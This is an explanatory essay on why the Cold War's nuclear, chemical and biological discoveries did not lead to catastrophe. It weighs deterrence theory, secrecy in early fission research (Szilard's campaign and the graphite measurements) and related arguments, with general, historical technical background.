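# Why the Cold War's dangerous scientific discoveries did not end in catastrophe

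## The hazardous discoveries of the Cold War and the catastrophes that did not follow

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and their allies, that began soon after the Second World War and ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991. During the Cold War and the decade before it, scientists in several countries found new ways to kill very large numbers of people. Physicists learned to release the energy of the atomic nucleus. Chemists made poisons that disable the nervous system, and biologists learned to turn diseases into weapons and, later, to move genes from one species into another. Governments built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and stored thousands of tons of nerve agent. Many well-informed people expected a disaster within their lifetimes, and historians and risk analysts still disagree about why none came.

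### The discoveries

Several of the discoveries in the table are older than the Cold War but belong to its history because the superpowers took them over after 1945 and built on them.

| Date | Discovery | What it made possible | Who held it during the Cold War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936–1944 | The first nerve agents: tabun, then sarin and soman | Poison weapons that kill in minutes, in small doses | Germany until 1945; then the United States, the Soviet Union and others, including Iraq in the 1980s |
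| 1938 | Nuclear fission | Nuclear reactors and the atomic bomb | Nobody in particular: the discoverers published it |
| 1940s onward | Weaponised pathogens, such as anthrax and, later, smallpox | Deliberate outbreaks of disease over wide areas | Britain in the early years, the United States until 1969, the Soviet Union throughout |
| 1945 | The atomic (fission) bomb | The destruction of a city with one weapon | The United States, the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964); India tested a device in 1974; Israel had an undeclared arsenal; South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them |
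| 1952 | The hydrogen (fusion) bomb | Explosions hundreds or thousands of times larger | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France |
| Early 1950s | VX and related nerve agents | Poisons that act through the skin and linger on the ground | Britain as discoverer; the United States and the Soviet Union as large producers |
| 1973 | Recombinant DNA | The transfer of genes between species | Any well-equipped laboratory: the discoverers published it |

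The device listed under 1952, which the United States exploded that November, was too unwieldy to use as a weapon, as Wang points out in *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*. The United States first tested a usable hydrogen bomb in March 1954, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. Recombinant DNA was a research technique that no state had asked for as a weapon. It is on the list because the scientists who developed it feared that it might accidentally produce a dangerous microbe, and because it widened what a weapons programme could attempt.

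### How the weapons differ

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron enters the nucleus of certain kinds of uranium or plutonium, the nucleus breaks apart, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes more than one new split, the reaction multiplies and the material explodes within a tiny fraction of a second. A bomb was therefore possible only if each split released enough neutrons, and at first nobody knew how many it released. The physicist Victor Weisskopf recalled in Physics Today (1978) that many of his colleagues had hoped the number would be too low for a bomb. It was high enough, and the first nuclear explosion took place in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

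Very few substances can sustain such a reaction. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are scarce, because the useful form of uranium makes up less than one percent of the natural metal and plutonium has to be made in reactors. A state that understands the physics therefore still needs large, expensive industrial plants to build a bomb.

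In fusion, by contrast, heavy forms of hydrogen join to make helium and release energy. This requires extreme heat, which in a weapon comes from a fission bomb that goes off first. Every hydrogen bomb therefore contains an atomic bomb, and a country that cannot obtain fissile material can build neither. Hydrogen bombs could be far more powerful than atomic bombs. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, and the American Castle Bravo test of March 1954 with that of 15 million tons. *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, equated a single bomb at the low end of the megaton range (a megaton is a million tons of TNT) with all the conventional bombs dropped on Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

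Chemical weapons kill by poisoning. A nerve agent blocks an enzyme that switches off signals from nerves to muscles, so the muscles seize and breathing fails. A heavy dose kills within minutes, but the poison does not multiply, and it harms only people reached by the vapour or droplets. Wind can carry it back over the attacker's own troops, and rain or heat can spoil an attack. Sarin evaporates quickly, while VX can make a place dangerous for days or weeks. Because deaths depend on how much agent reaches people, killing a million would require an enormous chemical attack.

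Biological weapons are slower and harder to control. Victims feel nothing for days, which makes a pathogen poorly suited to stopping an advancing army but helps hide who attacked. Some pathogens, such as anthrax, hardly ever spread from person to person, so an attack with them resembles a delayed chemical attack. Smallpox and pneumonic plague do spread between people. Unlike a bomb or a gas, a contagious agent can go on killing long after its release, in places the attacker never aimed at, including the attacker's own cities. A laboratory accident with a contagious agent can therefore be as serious as an attack, whereas an accident with a nerve agent stays local.

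Because of these differences, an explanation that fits one weapon well may explain little about another. The danger from nuclear weapons lay mostly in a decision to use them, or in a mistake that looked like such a decision. With contagious pathogens, ordinary laboratory work was also dangerous.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Here, a catastrophe is an event or chain of events that kills a million people or more within a few years. The threshold is high because the claim that the world came through the Cold War largely unscathed is false at any lower one. Nuclear tests injured people. *Experiment in Annihilation* describes how a Japanese trawler came into port after the March 1954 explosion with 23 crew members showing symptoms of acute radiation sickness. Laboratory accidents killed people, as did Egyptian gas attacks in Yemen and Iraqi ones in the 1980s.

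The definition of catastrophe covers only deaths that the hazardous discoveries caused, so it excludes the conventional fighting that killed more than a million people in Korea and more than a million in Vietnam. It also has a time limit, which excludes harms spread thinly over generations. That choice is debatable, because estimates of how many cancers the fallout from nuclear tests will eventually cause vary widely, and someone who adds up deaths over many decades could reach a different verdict. Still, no event between 1945 and 1991 indisputably passed the threshold. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which came just before the Cold War and killed well over 100,000 people, remain the only use of nuclear weapons in war.

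### What informed people expected

Some early forecasts were accurate. The Spectator recalled in March 1954 that, after Hiroshima, atomic scientists had expected both halves of the world to own many bombs within fifteen years, and by 1960 both did. Forecasts of what would happen then were much less accurate. The historian Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that as early as 1947 people regarded a third world war with nuclear weapons as all but inevitable, and he calls the whole record of nuclear prediction "abysmal".

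The best-known prediction of catastrophe came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent two decades as a government official. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled that in 1960 Snow said on the front page of the *New York Times* that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling added that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

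Snow's address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, differs a little from the version that became famous. It does not contain the phrase "mathematical certainty", and it predicts that "some of those bombs are going off" within ten years at most, which is a weaker claim than general war. Snow said scientists knew that plutonium was relatively easy to make and that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with bombs in perhaps six years. They also understood from the odds that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode, "through accident, or folly, or madness". But his prediction was conditional, as he said disaster was certain if the powers failed to restrict their weapons, starting with an agreement to stop nuclear tests.

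A test agreement was reached in 1963, but it allowed underground testing and the arms race continued. The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from roughly 20,000 in 1960 to a peak that Wang puts at 70,000 in 1986. Snow was right that China would soon have the bomb, but wrong that many other states would join it and wrong about the explosions. The partial agreement does not make Snow's forecast correct, because the weapons multiplied anyway. The small number of nuclear states might explain part of his error, although two of them had tens of thousands of weapons between them and plenty of opportunity for folly.

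President Kennedy feared that many more countries might acquire nuclear weapons. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked him about the stalled talks on a test ban (transcript in Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Kennedy replied that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. A moment later he spoke of a possible world, in the 1970s, in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard 2012) includes both estimates, but its quotation has an ellipsis after "by 1970" in place of the words "unless we are successful", which appear in the Medford Mail Tribune's report (1963).

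By 1975 six states had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons but had not openly tested one. Half a century later the total is still far below Kennedy's range. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

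The omitted words matter because Kennedy was describing what would happen if governments did nothing, and they then did a good deal. Gavin found in the archives that most American policymakers in the early 1960s thought the spread of the bomb regrettable and more or less unstoppable; Secretary of State Dean Rusk even suggested arming friendly countries such as India and Japan. After China's test in 1964, President Johnson appointed a committee, which urged him to make stopping the spread a far higher priority, and the change in policy helped lead to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Kennedy's prediction may therefore have failed more because of what governments did over the next five years than because he judged badly in 1963. It is also possible that most of the states on such lists never wanted the bomb very much. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is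 right.

### Why the outcome is a puzzle

Schelling summarized the nuclear record as "What a stunning achievement – or, if not achievement, what stunning good fortune." The outcome was better than informed people predicted, but it is hard to tell whether it was achievement or luck, because more than one explanation fits and there is only one history to examine.

The absence of an explosion between 1960 and 1991 suggests that the danger was a good deal smaller than Snow believed, but it doesn't show how small. Suppose Snow's certainty meant a 95 percent chance of at least one explosion in ten years, with the same risk, *p*, each year. Then (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, and *p* is about 26 percent. At that rate, the chance of 31 years without an explosion would be roughly one in 11,000. At a risk of one percent a year, the chance is about 73 percent, and at a tenth of a percent it is about 97 percent.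 The record would be unsurprising at either of these lower rates, although one is ten times the other.

Gavin, a historian, draws a similar lesson from his field. Historians have millions of pages on the origins of the First World War and still do not agree on what caused it, and explaining why a war never happened is harder. He also warns against concluding that the pessimists were foolish, since declassified papers show that several Cold War crises were more dangerous than people had thought.

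A great war may never have been likely. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1989 that the memory of the Second World War would have prevented a third even without nuclear weapons. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *A Dog That Didn't Bark* (2020) finds his claim somewhat plausible but still holds that the weapons changed how leaders behaved in particular crises. Gavin also notes that a Soviet Union devastated by war and an America with no wish for territory might not have fought in any case. If that is right, there is less to explain, but a reluctance to start wars does not protect against a false alarm or an escaped virus.

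There are four main explanations. Some writers credit deterrence, arguing that leaders did not attack because they expected retaliation to harm them more than the attack would benefit them. Others credit secrecy, arguing that governments kept the most dangerous knowledge from most of those who might have misused it, so few ever had the means. A third group credits restraint by scientists and governments, who limited their own research and weapons and came to share a taboo against using such weapons, believing it wrong whatever the advantage. A fourth group credits luck, arguing that part of the good outcome was due neither to anyone's control nor to a safeguard designed to prevent catastrophe.

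## Fear of retaliation as the explanation

Most strategists who offer an explanation for the absence of nuclear war credit deterrence, or fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for more than forty years but never fought each other directly, and for most of that time each could have destroyed the other.

### The long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the Cold War the "long peace", meaning that the great powers had not gone to war with one another. An essay from E-International Relations quotes him asking, in 1987, whether it was a stretch to apply the word "peace" to decades full of limited wars, revolutions and civil wars. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz noted that the Second World War followed the First within 21 years, whereas by 1980 the great powers had gone 35 years without another.

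Waltz credited two changes for the peace. The first was that there were only two great powers. Each knew who threatened it and relied mainly on its own forces, so neither had to guess what unreliable allies would do. The second was nuclear weapons. Before them, leaders could gamble on war because they expected even defeat to be bearable. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although they thought their forces evenly matched. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States even though its success depended on a series of events that were possible but not very likely. Gaddis also argued that nuclear weapons removed the optimism with which governments had gone to war.

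### The deterrence calculation

An attack is unattractive when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of retaliation as the attacker sees it, *L* is the loss that retaliation would inflict, and *G* is the expected gain. Dividing both sides by *L* gives *p* > *G*/*L*, so the larger the loss, the smaller the chance of retaliation that is enough to deter.

Suppose that in 1980 Soviet leaders valued a piece of neighbouring territory as much as 2 percent of Soviet industry. Waltz put the share of industrial capacity in the ten largest Soviet cities at about 25 percent. If retaliation would destroy those cities, an attack would stop being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation passed 8 percent (0.02/0.25). At a 20 percent chance, the leaders would expect to lose 5 percent of their industry for a gain of 2 percent. If the victim could retaliate only with conventional weapons and destroy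 3 percent of Soviet industry, the same attack would stay attractive until the chance of that loss passed 67 percent. These figures count only factories, and including the people in the cities would push the nuclear threshold far lower.

The result also holds if the estimates are far off. If retaliation destroyed half as much, the threshold would still be only 16 percent. Waltz thought this tolerance for error was the main difference from conventional war, in which a small misjudgement of relative strength can turn expected victory into defeat. He argued that a leader wondering whether the country would lose two cities or ten stops calculating risks and starts looking for ways to avoid them.

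The formula assumes that leaders lose nothing by doing nothing, which is not always true. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that starting a war one expects to lose can be rational if the alternative looks worse. If leaders expect to lose an amount *S* by doing nothing, retaliation deters them only when *p* > (*G* + *S*)/*L*. In the earlier example, if the regime faces a collapse that its leaders consider as bad as losing 30 percent of industry, the threshold becomes 0.32/0.25, or 128 percent, so no threat of retaliation is enough.

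Waltz answered that other states would take care never to drive a nuclear power into such a corner, and that nobody could demand its unconditional surrender. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits this fairly well, since Jervis found that as more evidence came out, the outcome looked more like a compromise and less like an American victory. But if it was a compromise, concessions deserve some of the credit for the peaceful ending.

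### Second-strike capability

Retaliation is likely only if some weapons survive the first attack. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. If neither side has one, each can hope to disarm the other by attacking first and must fear that the other hopes to do the same. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined how this fear might reinforce itself. One side considers striking because it fears a strike, the other knows this and becomes more likely to strike, and a small initial probability of attack grows. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen between two perfectly rational opponents.

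In the 1950s, most long-range nuclear weapons sat on bombers at known airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed them. From 1960, American submarines carried nuclear missiles into waters where the Soviet navy could not reliably find them. From 1962, the United States also put missiles in underground shafts of reinforced concrete, called hardened silos, which only a very close hit could destroy. The Soviet Union built up similar forces during the following decade. Waltz wrote that by 1981 a Soviet strike that wrecked the American land-based missiles would still have left thousands of warheads at sea and thousands of bombs in the air.

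Waltz thought much smaller forces would be enough to deter an attack, because no general can promise to destroy every weapon. In 1962 the American Tactical Air Command was sure it could destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying the rest. If a state has ten missiles and an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so at least one missile would probably survive.

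Whether one missile is enough depends on how much leaders care about one city. If the average large city in the Soviet example holds 2.5 percent of industry, losing it would barely outweigh the gain from conquest, and only leaders who value the inhabitants far above the factories would hold back. Waltz was confident that leaders would hold back, but American planners were not. Under Robert McNamara, secretary of defense in the 1960s, they required the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and at least half of Soviet industry, which Waltz called absurdly high. With a thousand missiles, about a hundred would survive the same attack, and the value leaders place on a single city would hardly matter.

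Waltz's first requirement was that a nuclear force be able to survive an attack. He also required that its survival not depend on firing early on a warning that may be false, and that nobody be able to set off the weapons by accident or without authority. A force that fails the last two requirements may still deter a deliberate attack while making an unintended war more likely.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

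The threat of retaliation can be hard to believe, because once a country's cities have been destroyed, its leaders gain nothing by destroying the attacker's and may provoke further strikes. The threat is even harder to believe when the victim is an ally. The United States, for example, would have to risk New York to retaliate for an attack on Paris. Waltz replied that uncertainty is enough to deter an attack, because an attacker who might lose everything will not count on the victim holding back.

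In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a threat whose final outcome the threatener does not fully control. In a crisis both sides put their forces on alert, which raises the risk that a false alarm, a panic or a misread signal will start a war. Even if Soviet leaders were certain that no American president would choose to destroy the world over a small aggression, they would still have to consider that the aggression might start a crisis, which might end in a war nobody had chosen.

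Schelling compared this with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive because it might capsize. Schelling thought American troops in Europe worked in a similar way. They might not stop a Soviet invasion, but each step in fighting them would slightly raise the chance of general war. He likened them to a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off that war. A threat of this kind is also less dangerous if it fails. If someone threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy advances anyway, there is still a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

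The purest form of this threat is a black box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner starts the wheel and shows the adversary that nobody can stop it until the demands are met. The owner also tells the adversary the exact odds that the box will start a total war on any given day. Those odds must be low because the owner shares the risk. Schelling mentioned a risk of 1 percent a week. The cumulative risk is nearly 10 percent after ten weeks and about 41 percent after a year, so the method makes sense only if the adversary can comply quickly.

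Deterrence through fear of losing control works only if the danger is real, which complicates the case for it. If that fear made leaders back away from confrontations, each confrontation carried some chance of ending in war before they did. Schelling himself pointed out that surviving a crisis does not prove it was safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not prove that the game is safe. This kind of deterrence therefore needs some luck to succeed, so the close calls of the period are relevant to both explanations, deterrence and luck.

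### Whether the great powers wanted to fight

This explanation assumes that somebody was tempted to attack, which Mueller denied in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). He gave four reasons why a third world war would have been unlikely even without the bomb. People remembered the Second World War, which had killed some 50 million. The two countries capable of starting another were the main victors of that war and were fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over invasion. And everyone had learned that small wars could grow. Mueller compared nuclear and conventional world war to jumping from the 50th floor and from the 5th. The higher jump is more terrifying to think about, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

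He also thought American industrial capacity would have deterred Stalin even without nuclear weapons. During World War II, the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots while fighting on two fronts itself. A Soviet army that overran Western Europe could not have stopped the Americans from mobilizing and counterattacking.

In the formula, Mueller is claiming that *G* was zero or less, which would mean that peace needed no nuclear threat. Later evidence on Soviet intentions supports him. Mueller (2018) cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who examined the documents and concluded that the nuclear threat had prevented nothing, because Soviet leaders never wanted to start a major war. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, based all its war plans on the assumption that NATO would attack first. The American diplomat George Kennan,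 who devised the policy of containing Soviet power, had also never believed that Soviet leaders thought invading Western Europe was in their interest.

Jervis agreed that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied and that the gains from war had shrunk, but he thought Mueller was wrong about the bomb. Most people in Germany and Japan survived the Second World War, many of them went on to prosper, and the Allies came out better off than if they had given in. A nuclear war would ruin both sides, perhaps beyond recovery, and could do so within days or hours, leaving no time to negotiate once the costs became clear.

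Without nuclear weapons, Jervis argued, governments would have kept looking for a way to win quickly and with few losses, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967, and eventually one of them might have thought it had found one. He also argued that Mueller's point about memory could support the opposite conclusion, because if the Soviet army had pushed the United States off the continent, Americans who dreaded another world war might have made peace rather than fight their way back. States that want only to keep what they have can still go to war, because measures that make one of them feel safe often frighten the other.

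The Korean War shows how hard it is to tell from individual cases whether nuclear weapons deterred war, because the facts fit two opposing readings. Stalin approved or at least accepted North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, when the United States had a vast lead in atomic weapons, and Mueller counts this as evidence against the bomb's influence. Waltz replies that American officials had publicly left South Korea outside the area they would defend, so no deterrent threat covered it.

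Mastny's evidence makes a planned Soviet invasion look improbable. But the Warsaw Pact dates from 1955, and the United States had the bomb throughout the Cold War, so no period of postwar Soviet conduct shows what Moscow would have wanted without it. Mueller concedes that nobody can rerun the period without the weapons. His argument is strongest on deliberate aggression. Jervis is more convincing on crises, because even a government that does not want to fight has reason to be more careful when a mistake could destroy it in an afternoon.

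### Wars against nuclear-armed states

If fear of nuclear weapons prevents war, it should work best on countries that cannot retaliate with their own. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, thought a monopoly on atomic bombs would deter the other side from war unless that side was directly attacked. *Tempting Fate*, by the political scientist Paul Avey (2019), shows that such monopolies often failed to prevent war. Using a standard list of conflicts, Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between non-nuclear states. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Vietnam fought China in 1979. There were also hundreds of smaller clashes.

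The counts rule out the idea that having the bomb frightens everyone else into submission, but they do not show that nuclear weapons had no effect. Pairs of non-nuclear states far outnumbered pairs with one nuclear member, and most nuclear states were great powers with interests and enemies in many places.

Avey argues that the weaker side works out what would make a nuclear strike worthwhile for its opponent and avoids doing it. Using the bomb could wreck the territory in dispute, harm friendly or neutral countries, bring in new enemies and encourage other states to build bombs of their own. If the challenger poses little danger, the nuclear state has no reason to accept those consequences. Avey therefore expects conventionally weak states to have more freedom to fight a nuclear power than strong ones, which must behave cautiously to avoid looking like a mortal threat. He also expects that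 in such wars the nuclear state will not face serious danger to its territory, its most important forces or the survival of its government.

The 1973 war fits that last prediction poorly. Jervis notes that Syria nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights, and that Israel had no reason to be confident the Syrians would stop there. Even so, Avey found that non-nuclear governments often took the other side's arsenal into account, which suggests that it limited what they tried to do. Waltz had already conceded much of this when he wrote that deterrence protects what a state plainly regards as vital but does little where the stakes are low or the territory is disputed. Many of his readers took him to be claiming more, but Avey's evidence is compatible with this narrower claim.

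### What deterrence cannot explain

The logic of deterrence does not apply to accidents and false alarms, because nobody weighs gains against losses before a bomber crashes or a radar registers the moon as a missile attack. Deterrence can add to this danger, since forces ready to retaliate at short notice are also ready to act on a mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued against Waltz that the more states have nuclear weapons, the more likely it becomes that an accident or a badly run military organization will cause a disaster. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That slightly overstates Sagan's advantage, because an accident can kill people without starting a war. But deterrence gives no reason to expect accidents to be rare or harmless, and it does not affect whether a pathogen escapes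 from a laboratory.

Deterrence by retaliation also requires someone to punish. A terrorist group has no cities to lose and may offer no target. States that might arm such a group do have cities, and Mueller argues that none would want to risk being blamed. Waltz said much the same about an anonymous nuclear attack by a state, whose leaders could never be sure of staying unidentified. Fear of retaliation can therefore help explain why governments did not give bombs away, but not why groups willing to die failed to make or steal one.

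A weapon cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Rumour may be enough. Waltz observed that Egypt could not tell whether Israel had no warheads, ten or twenty, and had to allow for all three. But the Soviet Union hid the large biological weapons programme it ran in violation of a 1972 treaty, and to the extent that it succeeded, the programme could not have deterred an American attack.

The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an American strike killed the leadership in Moscow. In the fullest accounts, the leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If contact with them then failed and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting the order to fire. Soviet designers had considered a version with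 no human in the final step, and accounts still differ on how automatic the finished system was.

Dead Hand resembled Schelling's black box because it took the decision to retaliate away from leaders, but Schelling's box works only if the adversary knows about it and knows the odds. Moscow kept Dead Hand secret, and the American public learned of it from the analyst Bruce Blair in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The system may have made retaliation more likely, but it could not make American leaders think retaliation was more likely when they considered an attack. The secrecy may have mattered little, since they already expected retaliation from Soviet submarines and silos. Dead Hand may also have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. If they were confident it would retaliate even if they were killed, they could wait to find out whether an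 attack was real.

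## Secrecy as the explanation

Fear of retaliation does not deter a group with no cities to lose. Secrecy might stop such a group, because it cannot use a weapon it is unable to make or obtain. According to this explanation, the people who first understood the most dangerous discoveries kept the details secret, so only a few governments ever became able to kill on an enormous scale.

Secrecy can be useful even if it is temporary. The physicists who tried to keep fission research secret in 1939 feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb for the approaching war. If secrecy delayed that bomb until Germany had lost, the delay would have been as good as preventing it altogether. The Soviet Union faced no such deadline, so secrecy could only delay its bomb. That delay was still valuable if governments used the extra years to make their weapons safer or to negotiate limits on them.

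### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together what Szilard did next from private papers and interviews. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind.

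News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He saw at once that his chain reaction would work if each split nucleus released enough neutrons. When he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard wrote that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

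On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. He said that physicists in New York might propose holding back results, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

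Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi believed publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission.

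At the end of March, Weisskopf cabled Joliot's colleague Hans Halban with a more careful proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that it would work but agreed to go along, which left only the French to accept.

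Joliot replied in early April that he would publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed to be first with their discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. As far as they could tell, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, with no word of support from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany, and a mistaken American press report had convinced them that the key result was already public.

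Several of these reasons were sound, given what Joliot knew. Silence fails if one laboratory breaks it. If each of ten laboratories has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is about 35 percent. The same arithmetic made Waltz confident that at least one of ten missiles would survive an attack, but here it makes safety less likely.

The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. Within weeks both countries had begun official research. These responses are the best evidence that publication mattered, and therefore that withholding the paper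 could have delayed the research.

Secrecy would probably have caused a delay of months, not years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently, within about a week of one another, after hearing of fission. Harteck also had a motive that had little to do with Joliot's result. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) quotes his later explanation that science in Germany then had no financial support.

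### Voluntary censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard hoped the official uranium committee in Washington would impose secrecy, but in April 1940 an admiral merely suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun by holding back his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, one of Fermi's students, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb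 without realizing it. He also delayed publication at Szilard's request.

In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative, Breit asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee approved the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest privately, promising their authors credit later.

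Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. It succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan also relied on a few journal editors and an institution physicists already trusted, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree.

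Withholding Turner's paper kept the idea of plutonium from Germany for at most two months, since Ord dates the German discovery of the idea to July 1940. The Soviet Union learned of it only in March 1943, from spies, although the neptunium letter had been in print for almost three years.

### The graphite question

Fermi also kept secret a measurement he and Anderson made in the spring of 1940, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen and came mainly from one plant in Norway. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the carbon measurement, but he agreed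 when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually made the same request.

German experimenters then concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Their colleagues turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

The usual story blames a mistake by Walther Bothe, who tested German graphite in January 1941. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reconstructed his experiment and reached a different conclusion. Bothe put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite and measured the diffusion length *L*, which indicates how far neutrons travel before the graphite absorbs them. He then calculated

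σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where σₐ measures how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron, σₛ how readily it scatters one, and *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume. With *L* at 36 centimetres, he got 9.2 millibarns, the millibarn being a unit for such probabilities. To find out how much of this was due to impurities, he burned some graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. He attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. The true value for carbon is about 3.2.

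American and German physicists had both used a value for σₛ that was about a fifth too low, which made absorption look higher than it was. Correcting this lowers the figure for Bothe's graphite from 9.2 to 7.7. Most of the remaining gap came from boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The ash test missed it because some boron escapes as a gas when graphite burns, which nobody fully understood until the 1950s.

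Bothe correctly measured how strongly German graphite absorbed neutrons, though he was wrong about carbon itself. With the same correction, the American grades in Fermi's experiments have absorption cross-sections of 4.1 to 5.5 millibarns, so the best German material absorbed 1.4 to 1.9 times as many neutrons as they did. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke. Germany's supply of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and extra heating does not remove boron.

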